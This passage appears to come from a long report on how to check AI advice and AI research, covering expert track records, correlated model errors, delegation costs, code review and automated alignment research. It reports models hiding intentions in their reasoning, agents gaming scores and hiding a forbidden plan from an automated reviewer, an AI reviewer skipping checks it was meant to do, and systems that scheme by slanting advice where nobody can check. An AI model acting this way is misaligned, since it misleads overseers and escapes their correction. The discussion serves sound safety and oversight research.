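Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, although a layperson would seem to need expertise to judge an expert's past answers. He replies that a question can be out of a layperson's reach at one time and easy later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Strategic advice rarely becomes easy to check in this way. Clients therefore judge a strategist by answers to related questions that have become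 easy to check, such as who would win an election, and assume that the skill carries over. AI forecasters now have such records, mostly on questions that resolve within months.

Credentials can give us a reason to trust experts who have no track record of their own. Goldman argues that if a few experts have proved themselves on questions that laypeople could later check, we can reasonably expect similar skill from the people they train. This works because students learn in much the same way as their teachers did. For an AI system, the closest equivalent is the record of the previous version, but a change in training can alter the new version's strengths in ways that nobody predicted. Exam results don't solve this problem, because exams cover only checkable tasks.

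An adviser's interests are often easier to find out than their skill. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI system's developer earns fees, though the system itself does not. Training on approval can also make a system agree with its client, a bias that a declaration of interests would not list.

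Clients can sue or dismiss a human adviser, which encourages care where a court or an employer can recognise carelessness. Deloitte, for example, repaid part of its fee over invented sources. The threat encourages much less care when nobody can establish the quality of the advice, because the client can't prove that a better strategy was available. An AI system has no licence or pension to lose, so somebody else has to answer for its mistakes. A post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that an agency should explain AI-supported decisions in ordinary language, as it would explain decisions made by an official, partly because this keeps the agency fully responsible for them. That responsibility gives the agency a reason to be careful but doesn't improve the system's advice.

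Goldman also argues that if one expert in a debate rebuts every point and the other has no replies, a layperson can cautiously conclude that the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence of expertise because coaching can produce them. They are almost no evidence when they come from AI, since chatbots can also argue persuasively for false claims.

### What is a second opinion worth?

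Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show that a second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A thousand disciples who repeat whatever their guru says therefore add no support to the guru's opinion. Suppose a ministry is 70% sure of a recommendation after hearing one adviser. If a second adviser would agree 90% of the time whether the first is right or wrong, agreement leaves the ministry at 70%. If the second would agree 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% when the first is wrong, agreement raises it to 78%.

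If the advisers give numbers, such as the cost of a three-month delay, a standard statistical formula gives how much averaging them improves accuracy. Suppose their errors are equally large on average, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of n estimates then has (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single estimate, so it is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates.

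| Number of advisers | Worth in independent advisers if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

If one adviser's estimate is typically off by $10 million, the average of ten such estimates is off by about $3 million when their errors are independent and by $8 million when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.6. Any number of such advisers is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, which is 1.67 when ρ is 0.6. Two advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth the same. A ministry that has asked one AI system would therefore gain more from one equally accurate adviser whose errors are that weakly correlated with the system's than from a hundred similar systems.

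The available measurements show how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice tests, but they don't give ρ for strategic estimates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. In one large set of results, the two chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random. In another set, they did so 60% of the time, roughly double the chance level or more. More accurate models shared more errors, so a ministry that picks the few best systems for second opinions may also be picking the most similar ones.

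These percentages can't be put into the formula, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't show how often one model is wrong when the other is. They also depend on the questions, since models may choose an especially tempting wrong option without having anything else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models' wrong answers to the same question agree.

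A second opinion from another company's model may not help much. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 hard science questions to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, and all four got six of them wrong. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, though the sample was too small to rule out coincidence.

Human experts also make the same mistakes as each other, as the agencies that misjudged Iraq's weapons did. Goldman notes that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third expert, even if they never influence each other. The test results therefore show that agreement between AI systems is weak evidence, but not that it is weaker evidence than agreement between people.

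### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

The best-developed case for a stricter standard is by Bowkis and colleagues, who give five reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Their subject is AI safety research, but their reasons also apply to strategic advice. One is that shared training leads AI systems to make similar errors. Another is that training on reviewers' approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Human consultants also learn to please their clients, but not through millions of rounds of training on client approval.

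AI systems also make mistakes that people rarely make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that builds a test of whether a model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model could infer the test's purpose from the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

The volume of AI advice is a more ordinary problem. If a system can write fifty memos in the time a person takes to write one, there are more errors in total, and reviewers have less time for each memo. The remaining reason, that AI may use arguments people can't follow, is more speculative. An official can refuse to act on a memo they don't understand, but they then lose any good advice in it.

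An AI adviser could have a hidden aim, as some human advisers do. Governments guard against lobbyists and spies with vetting and disclosure rules. When some advice can't be checked, a system with a hidden aim could answer correctly wherever an error might be noticed and slant only the rest. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats scheming as a large part of the difficulty of relying on AI for hard-to-check work. It recommends using systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, partly because weaker ones are less likely to scheme. It adds that a system without hidden aims may still do this work badly, since people can't directly train or test it on tasks whose results they can't judge. A ministry that follows this advice wouldn't automatically replace its AI adviser with each more capable model.

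A popular model also advises many clients at once. Suppose 200 ministries each make one decision on advice that is wrong 5% of the time. If their advisers make unrelated errors, about 10 decisions will be wrong, and almost never more than 25. If all 200 use one model, and its errors come from a single blind spot, the expected number is still 10, but there is a 5% chance that every decision will be wrong. A developer can correct a known flaw for all 200 ministries with one update, but a flaw may go undiscovered if nobody can check the advice.

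### The charge of a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics expect more transparency from AI than from people. A loan officer may decide largely on how likeable an applicant seems in the first few seconds, then invent a sensible reason. People don't expect to inspect the officer's brain processes, yet many proposals for AI treat access to a system's inner workings as the ideal. In 2018, a House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues would have AI systems explain their decisions as people do, by referring to beliefs and goals.

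According to Young (2022), the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people wrongly believe that they understand how humans make decisions. This mistake may explain the double standard. Human advisers may also deserve less trust than they get. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that under uncertainty their judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than chance. The Canadian intelligence analysts did far better than chance, so the claim about chance can't hold for all experts, but it may hold for the explanations and conditional forecasts that nobody scored.

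*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a stricter standard for algorithms than for people, using the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max whose crash killed 189 people. An explanation in terms of beliefs and goals would be that the control system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to push the nose down. Engineers also need to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which was faulty. They can inspect and change an algorithm much more easily than anyone can change a brain, so they are also more responsible for what it does.

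Some systems, such as an image recogniser that combines pixel colours by a long formula, also use internal features that match no belief a person could state. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that an explanation in ordinary words may then misdescribe how the system reached its answer. Language models explain their answers in words, but the experiments with hints show that these explanations can be misleading too.

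The Boeing example supports inspecting a system after a known failure. Investigators knew the plane had crashed and could trace the crash to the sensor. A ministry with a bad memo has no known failure to trace, so even full access to the model might not help it find the fault.

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that a stricter standard for AI can be justified even if AI is as transparent as people are, because human opacity is stable, similar from person to person and fairly safe. An AI system might find a strange way to follow its instructions that no human adviser would consider, and a plausible explanation afterwards would hide the problem. Hill would treat people the same way if they were as varied as AI systems, changed as fast and might be as indifferent to others. His criteria favour AI in one respect. Copies of one model are more alike than any group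 of people, so tests of one copy are good evidence about the others until the developer replaces the model.

The strongest argument for holding AI and human advice to the same standard is that an AI adviser can be tested more thoroughly. A ministry can run one on thousands of cases whose outcomes are known but too recent to be in its training data, then repeat any of them with one detail changed. No human strategist has judged that many comparable questions in a career.

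### Equal risk, different evidence

A compromise would be to set the same risk limit for human and AI advisers, and to ask each for whatever evidence is needed to show that it stays within the limit. Suppose a ministry accepts a 5% chance that a memo is badly wrong and still passes review. If 10% of a human adviser's memos are badly wrong and reviewers catch half of those, the adviser just meets the limit. If 8% of an AI system's memos are badly wrong but reviewers catch only a quarter of those, the risk is 6%, so the system fails although it makes fewer serious mistakes. It would pass if reviewers caught 40% of them.

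To apply the limit, the ministry needs to know the error rate and the detection rate. By the rule of three, 60 settled cases without a bad error would show with 95% confidence that bad errors occur in fewer than 5% of such cases. An AI system can attempt that many in a day. To estimate the detection rate, the ministry could use a kind of test that Bowkis and colleagues propose for methods of supervising AI, giving its reviewers questions that specialists can settle but the reviewers can't, and counting the wrong answers they accept. For both tests, the ministry would have to assume that the results carry over to questions that nobody can settle. It makes the same assumption about human advisers, but has much longer experience of them to support it.

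This compromise doesn't work well for hidden aims. If a system slants its advice only where nobody can check, testing it on settled cases won't reveal the slant, however many the ministry runs. The ministry would need evidence about how the developer trained the system and whether anyone has tried to provoke it into deception. The system's record and its agreement with similar systems can't replace that evidence.

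The limit on risk also has to cover all the decisions a model influences. If 200 ministries rely on one model, a 5% risk of error in each memo could mean a 5% chance that all 200 memos are wrong at once, which a government might reasonably refuse to accept. A consultancy that gave 200 ministries the same advice should have to meet the same stricter limit, so applying it to the model would not be a double standard.

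## When is AI work worth delegating, given what it costs to check?

An organisation that knows how often an AI system is wrong, and how many of its errors reviewers catch, can also work out whether using the system saves anything. The common rule is to delegate a task when checking the result takes less effort than doing the work. Tasks that meet Wei's conditions for easy verification clearly satisfy this rule. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) contrasts running a program or clicking a link, which takes much less effort than writing the program or finding the page, with checking a translation properly, which requires someone to translate the text again.

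One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* refines the rule by accounting for failed attempts. If a task takes a person seven hours, an AI system does it acceptably 72% of the time, and judging an attempt takes an hour, then someone who tries the AI first and redoes its failures themselves spends about three hours on average (1 + 0.28 × 7), plus the time to write the request. The author estimates the average saving at three hours.

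*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on work from 44 occupations, reports that experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 finished 90 times faster than the experts, but its work beat theirs only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each attempt and redoes the failures, the speed-up shrinks to 1.12 times. Newer models succeed more often, but Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that even a perfect model that answered instantly would make this workflow only 3.7 times faster (404/109), because the expert would still have to review its work.

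Both calculations assume that the reviewer catches every bad answer. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Among the pieces of GPT-5's work that lost to the expert's, other experts rated about 3% catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis.

### Counting the errors that get through

A fuller rule includes undetected errors. Let p be the chance that the AI's work is right, d the detection rate of the check, and L the cost of an undetected error. Let Ca, Cv and Ch be the costs of producing the work with AI, checking it, and having a person do it. Delegating then has an expected cost of

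Ca + Cv + (1 − p) × d × Ch + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

When the check catches an error, a person redoes the work at cost Ch. When it misses one, the organisation loses L. If a person does the work from the start, the expected cost is Ch plus that person's error rate times L. The table applies this to two invented cases, with all costs in hours.

| | Patch | Strategy memo |
|---|---|---|
| Person does the work (Ch) | 8 | 40 |
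| AI does the work (Ca) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Checking the AI's work (Cv) | 2 | 30 |
| Chance that the AI is right (p) | 80% | 80% |
| Detection rate (d) | 90% | 30% |
| Cost of an undetected error (L) | 40 | 1,000 |
| Person's error rate | 5% | 10% |
| **Expected cost of delegating** | **4.3** | **173** |
| **Expected cost without AI** | **10** | **140** |

The common rule favors delegating both tasks, because checking takes 2 hours instead of 8 for the patch and 30 instead of 40 for the memo. The fuller rule favors delegating only the patch. Of 100 memos by the AI, 20 would be wrong and reviewers would miss 14 of those, while a person would write 10 wrong ones. Even if checking the memo took no time, delegating it would still take 143 hours, counting losses from errors. Delegating the memo is worthwhile only if the detection rate rises above 47%, the AI's accuracy rises above 85%, or the loss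 from an undetected error falls below about 180 hours.

The formula leaves out some smaller costs, such as the chance that a person who redoes the work also gets it wrong, which adds about 0.4 hours to the patch and 6 to the memo. The comparison also assumes that nobody reviews the human memo. If a colleague spent 30 hours reviewing it and caught 30% of the errors, the expected cost would be 141 hours, almost the same as before.

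For a real memo, nobody knows p or d with much confidence, so Lijo recommends reporting how large the loss from an error must be to flip the decision. Readers can then judge whether their own errors would lose them more than that. He applies this to an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those with the model took 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it. The model was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

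### When the person delegating doesn't bear the loss

The ministry bears most of the loss from a bad memo, but an official decides how to produce it. Suppose the official would bear a tenth of the loss, or 100 hours. For the official, writing the memo takes 50 expected hours (40 hours of work plus a 10% chance of losing 100), delegating and checking it takes 47, and delegating without checking takes 20.5. The official will therefore delegate and skip the check, which raises the ministry's expected total from 140 hours to 200.

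Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict with a model close to the formula above, except that the worker also chooses how much effort to put into checking. In the model, workers do best by doing everything themselves, delegating everything and checking it, or delegating everything unchecked, so a slight change in their skill or in the AI can make them switch abruptly. They also show that AI can lower the value of someone's work to the employer even if that person is rational and knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

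A more accurate AI can leave the ministry worse off. If the AI were right only half the time, the official would narrowly prefer to write the memo. At 60% accuracy, the official would delegate without checking, and the ministry's expected loss would rise from 140 hours to 400. The ministry would be better off than it was without AI only once accuracy passed 86%. One remedy Huang and colleagues examine is to reward checking directly, which works only if the employer can observe it.

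Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from radiology data. One clinician diagnosed 38 cases, getting 45% right alone and 39% right with AI, and spent about a third less time on each case with AI. The AI alone got 37% right. From this, they calculate that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. That figure is very uncertain because it depends on a difference of one case between the clinician with AI (15 right) and the AI alone (14 right). Huang and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

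### How long should a check take?

Longer checks catch more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the last. Lijo assumes that the chance of missing an error shrinks exponentially with checking time. In his example, a checker needs 5 minutes on average to find an error, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error wastes 600. Checking then saves time only if the AI's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. A checker who knows the error rate should spend 12 minutes on each output if 10% are wrong and 4 minutes if 2% are.

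In both cases, 0.85% of outputs still reach the user with an error, because the checker spends less time checking when the AI improves. Until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, a better model makes the work faster but not more accurate. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that reach the user. This constant rate depends on the assumed detection curve, and under other curves the rate changes as the AI improves.

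A checker who trusts the AI too much works faster and misses more. Lijo tested this with a Claude model as the reviewer, not with people. The model checked briefs containing nine figures each against company filings, and was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Thirty percent of the briefs contained an error. When the model was told the true error rate, no errors got through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

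Warning the model to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment covers only one model and planted errors, but it suggests that an organisation shouldn't let the developer's accuracy claims determine how much an automated reviewer checks.

### Is checking becoming the scarce resource?

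Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to check will limit how much value an economy gets from AI. In their model, more computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate, while the cost of checking depends on an expert's wage and experience and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. The patch is cheap both to automate and to check. The memo belongs in what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where AI can do the work cheaply but nobody can afford to check it. Companies will use AI for such work anyway, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the harm, as with the official and the ministry.

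They also predict that checking will get harder as AI takes over the routine work through which junior staff become experts. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray cites a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI as an early sign of this. The fall is evidence that fewer people are being trained, but it doesn't yet show that checking has become worse.

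The paper is theoretical, and its main claim is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a machine can run, such as a software test, as production, so only checks that need scarce human time count as checking. Their argument is therefore strongest for work like the memo, and weakest where organisations can keep automating human checks.

Software companies provide most of the field evidence. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

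| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, so most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Neither the share of changes that developers later undid nor the share of follow-up fixes rose, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company now spends less effort checking each change, but the effect on the share of defects its reviewers catch is unknown.

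Other evidence mostly points the same way. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most open-source pull requests written with AI without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more mixed results. In open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 points lower, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Some projects therefore seem to keep up with review, while others can't, such as those whose maintainers face Glasswing's backlog.

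### When spot checks are enough

Checking only a sample saves time but catches few errors. An agency that checks 5% of an AI's outputs finds at most 5% of the mistakes. A sample is mainly useful for estimating the error rate, which the agency can use to decide whether to check the rest. By the formula, checking an output is worthwhile if (1 − p) × d × (L − Ch) is greater than Cv.

Suppose an agency has an AI system copy one figure from each of 10,000 scanned reports. *LLM's Verification Problem* gives a similar task as an example of work that is almost as hard to check as to do, because the checker has to find the right table again. If copying or checking a figure takes 3 minutes, either job takes 500 hours, so there is no reason to delegate under the common rule that checking should take less time than doing the work. But if a wrong figure takes an hour to sort out later, and checkers always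 notice errors, checking saves time only if more than 5.3% of the figures are wrong (3/57). If the agency checked 57 figures at random and found no errors, it could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the error rate is below that threshold. Those checks would take under three hours, and the agency could then use the other figures unchecked.

If a wrong figure wasted 200 hours, the threshold error rate would be 0.025%. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 12,000 checks without an error, more than there are reports. So the agency would have to check every figure, which takes as long as copying them all by hand.

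In one case in Lijo's experiment, review turned out to be unnecessary. A cheap model wrote 140 briefs without a mistake, which implies an error rate below about 2% if each brief counts as an independent test. Checking was worth its cost only if the error rate was above 4.5%. Having a stronger model review the drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having it write the briefs alone, and the review caught no mistakes.

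A sample can mislead if the errors cluster. If the AI misreads only the 1% of reports that have an unusual layout, 57 random checks have a 56% chance of including none of them. The agency can avoid this by sampling each layout separately. It should also draw a new sample when the developer replaces the model.

Spot checks are a poor safeguard against rare disasters. If one of 10,000 outputs would cause irreversible harm, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it. The average harm from an error is also a poor guide to whether to delegate when a single error could ruin the organisation, or when many ministries act on the same mistaken advice. In these cases, the organisation has to check every output that could do such harm, or not delegate that work.

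When risks differ less sharply, reviewers can spend more time where an error would do more harm. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. That saves time, but an AI that mistakes a dangerous change for a harmless one will steer the reviewer away from it.

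### Asking for work that is easier to check

The person delegating can ask for evidence along with the work. If an AI system supplies a patch with the original exploit, several variants and tests of normal behaviour, checking might take half an hour instead of two hours. The expected time spent on the patch would then fall from 4.3 hours to 2.8. If the system supplies a formal proof, a person needs to read only the theorem and its assumptions.

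For the memo, the evidence has to help reviewers find more errors, because checking faster wouldn't be enough. The ministry could ask for the exact passage behind each factual claim, a spreadsheet with the calculation, and a list of assumptions and rejected options. If this raised the detection rate from 30% to 60% for the same 30 hours of checking, the expected total would fall from 173 hours to 115, below the 140 hours for a memo written by a person.

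Lijo predicts that work that is easier to verify will contain fewer missed errors and take less time overall, while a more accurate model will mainly save time. His experiment did not test this prediction. Evidence from the AI can reassure reviewers without helping them find errors. Tests written by the same system may repeat its misunderstanding of the task, and readers in the puzzle experiment found fewer errors in the format they liked best. The ministry can check whether the AI's evidence helps by planting errors in old memos and giving reviewers the evidence for only some of the memos.

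It can also delegate part of the task. Suppose 25 of the memo's 40 hours go into gathering facts, and an official can check facts gathered by AI in 8 hours. Delegating only the fact-gathering would save about 17 hours, though any factual errors the official misses would reduce the benefit. The official would still choose the options and judge the risks, the parts where a reviewer is least likely to notice a mistake.

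## How does this compare with alignment research, and where should AI labor on safety be trusted?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. It ranges from work that is almost as easy to check as a patch to work that is as hard to check as a strategy memo. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts this research by how people can tell whether it is good.

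Experiments settle some questions in alignment research. In the easiest cases, a single number measures success, such as how often a model flatters its users. More often, researchers have to interpret their results, as biologists do, but a wrong interpretation usually leads to predictions that later experiments contradict. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2025 study that trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but hid its intentions.

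Formal methods settle another part, because anyone competent can check a proof. But Carlsmith notes that much of the value of formal alignment work comes from turning an idea such as "agency" into a mathematical definition, and no proof can show that the definition captures the idea. The wrong rounding formula in libcrux's specification was a small example of this problem.

He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes describing how an AI system might become dangerous, criticising safety methods that nobody can test yet, and planning overall strategy. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it would not count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also stop being conceptual, as some did when models became capable enough for researchers to test theories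 about AI deception experimentally.

Carlsmith thinks people judge conceptual work poorly, citing how long disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics last. He is somewhat hopeful because philosophers who disagree about the answers often agree about which papers are good. This agreement would help a developer who wants AI work to match that of the best human researchers, even if nobody could tell whether the work's conclusions were true.

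### What automated researchers have done

The most thorough test of AI on the measurable part of alignment research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes. Five Claude agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, then repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. An automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

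For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the fault in longer conversations with an automated auditor. The improvements were partial. On sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Methods tuned to a single benchmark did not carry over to others, so the result depended on people having already built several good benchmarks for each fault.

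The study also compared the AI researchers with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person spent up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the AI researchers had little to beat. Chen and his co-authors don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that many attempts with feedback can beat one attempt without it, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI had better research judgement.

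A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. Most were unchanged methods resubmitted for another chance at a higher score. Others involved training on data that imitated the benchmark, or hiding a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked. But Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on each flagged case, so the 2.4% would leave out any cheating that the model tends to overlook.

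In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, close to the 72% of the released version, which received Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covers only the ten faults.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the study, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and says that researchers have instead built tools that measure common failures. The same asymmetry exists with software flaws. One transcript can show that a model deceives people, but a claim that it is aligned covers every situation it might meet. People also already knew about the ten faults and could measure them. Chen and colleagues point out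 that an AI researcher has nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research questions without a score. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

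The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model use. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, and the work did not improve because they didn't know when to start again.

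Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways, but newer models may do better. The graders easily recognised the failures because they had spent months on the same questions, and a reviewer with only an afternoon and no background might have missed some.

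### From research results to a safety assessment

A developer has to combine many such results to decide whether a new system is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues base this decision on an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming. They argue that a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess the next could go badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

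One reason is that a developer can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models that they have deliberately made misaligned, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Experts then have to judge how much they can learn from these about the real system, and they may all misjudge it in the same way.

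Another reason is that the evidence is correlated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is scheming, and researchers run ten studies to check. A system that isn't scheming passes every study, and one that is scheming passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent and the system passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every study. Then the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. More studies based on the same theory could never bring it below 2.4%.

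Each of the ten studies could be sound on its own, so a reviewer who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong. Bowkis and colleagues add that the connections between studies may be much harder to see than a shared theory, and that they can change suddenly when a new system learns a strategy that earlier studies had ruled out. Picking a few key studies would simplify the assessment but make it depend on the judgement of whoever picked them, possibly an AI system.

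A mistake in a safety assessment may come to light only after the developer has deployed the system, too late for the slow correction that science relies on. By then the system may be in a position to do serious harm, and it may also be helping to assess its successor. Carlsmith contrasts alignment with research on making AI more capable, where a company whose training run fails can try again.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. Their argument is about what happens when this stops being true. Carlsmith agrees that combining the evidence is partly a conceptual task, but he is cautiously optimistic that for AI systems about as good as the best human researchers, the conceptual part would be small enough for people to do mostly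 by themselves. The invented example fits both views, because it leaves people only one conceptual question to examine at length, whether the theory is right, but nearly all of the remaining risk depends on that question and none of the ten studies can settle it.

### Alignment research beside other kinds of work

The table compares alignment research with the work that earlier sections covered. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in those sections.

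| Kind of work | Strongest check | When the answer comes | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | New attacks on the patched program, and comparison with a correct version | Hours | Faults on inputs that nobody tried |
| Vulnerability report | Running the proof of vulnerability | Minutes | Whether the flaw matters in real use |
| Claim that no flaws remain | Formal proof | When someone completes the proof, if ever | Errors in the specification, and code outside the proof |
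| Short-range forecasts | Scores over hundreds of questions | Months | Skill on unfamiliar kinds of question |
| Forecasts a decade out | Scores, once the questions resolve | About ten years | Whether a newer model would do as well |
| Legal draft | Test cases with agreed results | Hours for the text, years for its effects | Cases nobody thought of, and whether the rule works |
| Strategic memo | Audit of sources, calculations and assumptions | Days for the audit, never for the choice itself | Missing options, shared assumptions and what the alternative would have led to |
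| Empirical alignment work | Repeated experiments, unseen benchmarks and audits | Hours to weeks | Failures without a test, and behaviour in new situations |
| Conceptual alignment work | Criticism by experts | When someone finds a way to test it, perhaps after deployment | Errors that the experts share |

Carlsmith thinks that conceptual alignment research is harder to evaluate than other AI work that bears on safety, such as forecasting and cybersecurity. The table supports this for software flaws and short-range forecasts, but not for strategy. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests testing an AI system's research ability in a field such as string theory by withholding known results from its training data and seeing whether it can rediscover them. He expects good strategic decisions to be harder to test with historical examples. Conceptual claims about alignment sometimes become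 testable, unlike claims about what a rejected option would have led to. Researchers also mostly agree that an AI system shouldn't deceive its operators, whereas people often dispute the aims of a strategy.

Strategic advice therefore seems harder to check than conceptual alignment research, though errors in alignment research may be harder to survive. The two also overlap, because Carlsmith counts overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) as conceptual alignment research. Deciding whether to deploy a system on the basis of a safety assessment is difficult both because nobody can test the assessment in advance and because people may disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

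### Start where checks are strong

Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first, then use a great deal of it to find better ways of checking the rest of alignment research. For example, AI researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether a debate between two models helps those people spot them. They could also test whether physicists from other specialties can use an AI system to reproduce string theory results that they couldn't judge unaided. Carlsmith argues that people wouldn't necessarily need to do a great deal of conceptual alignment research themselves before building an AI that does it, just as they wouldn't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI that does physics.

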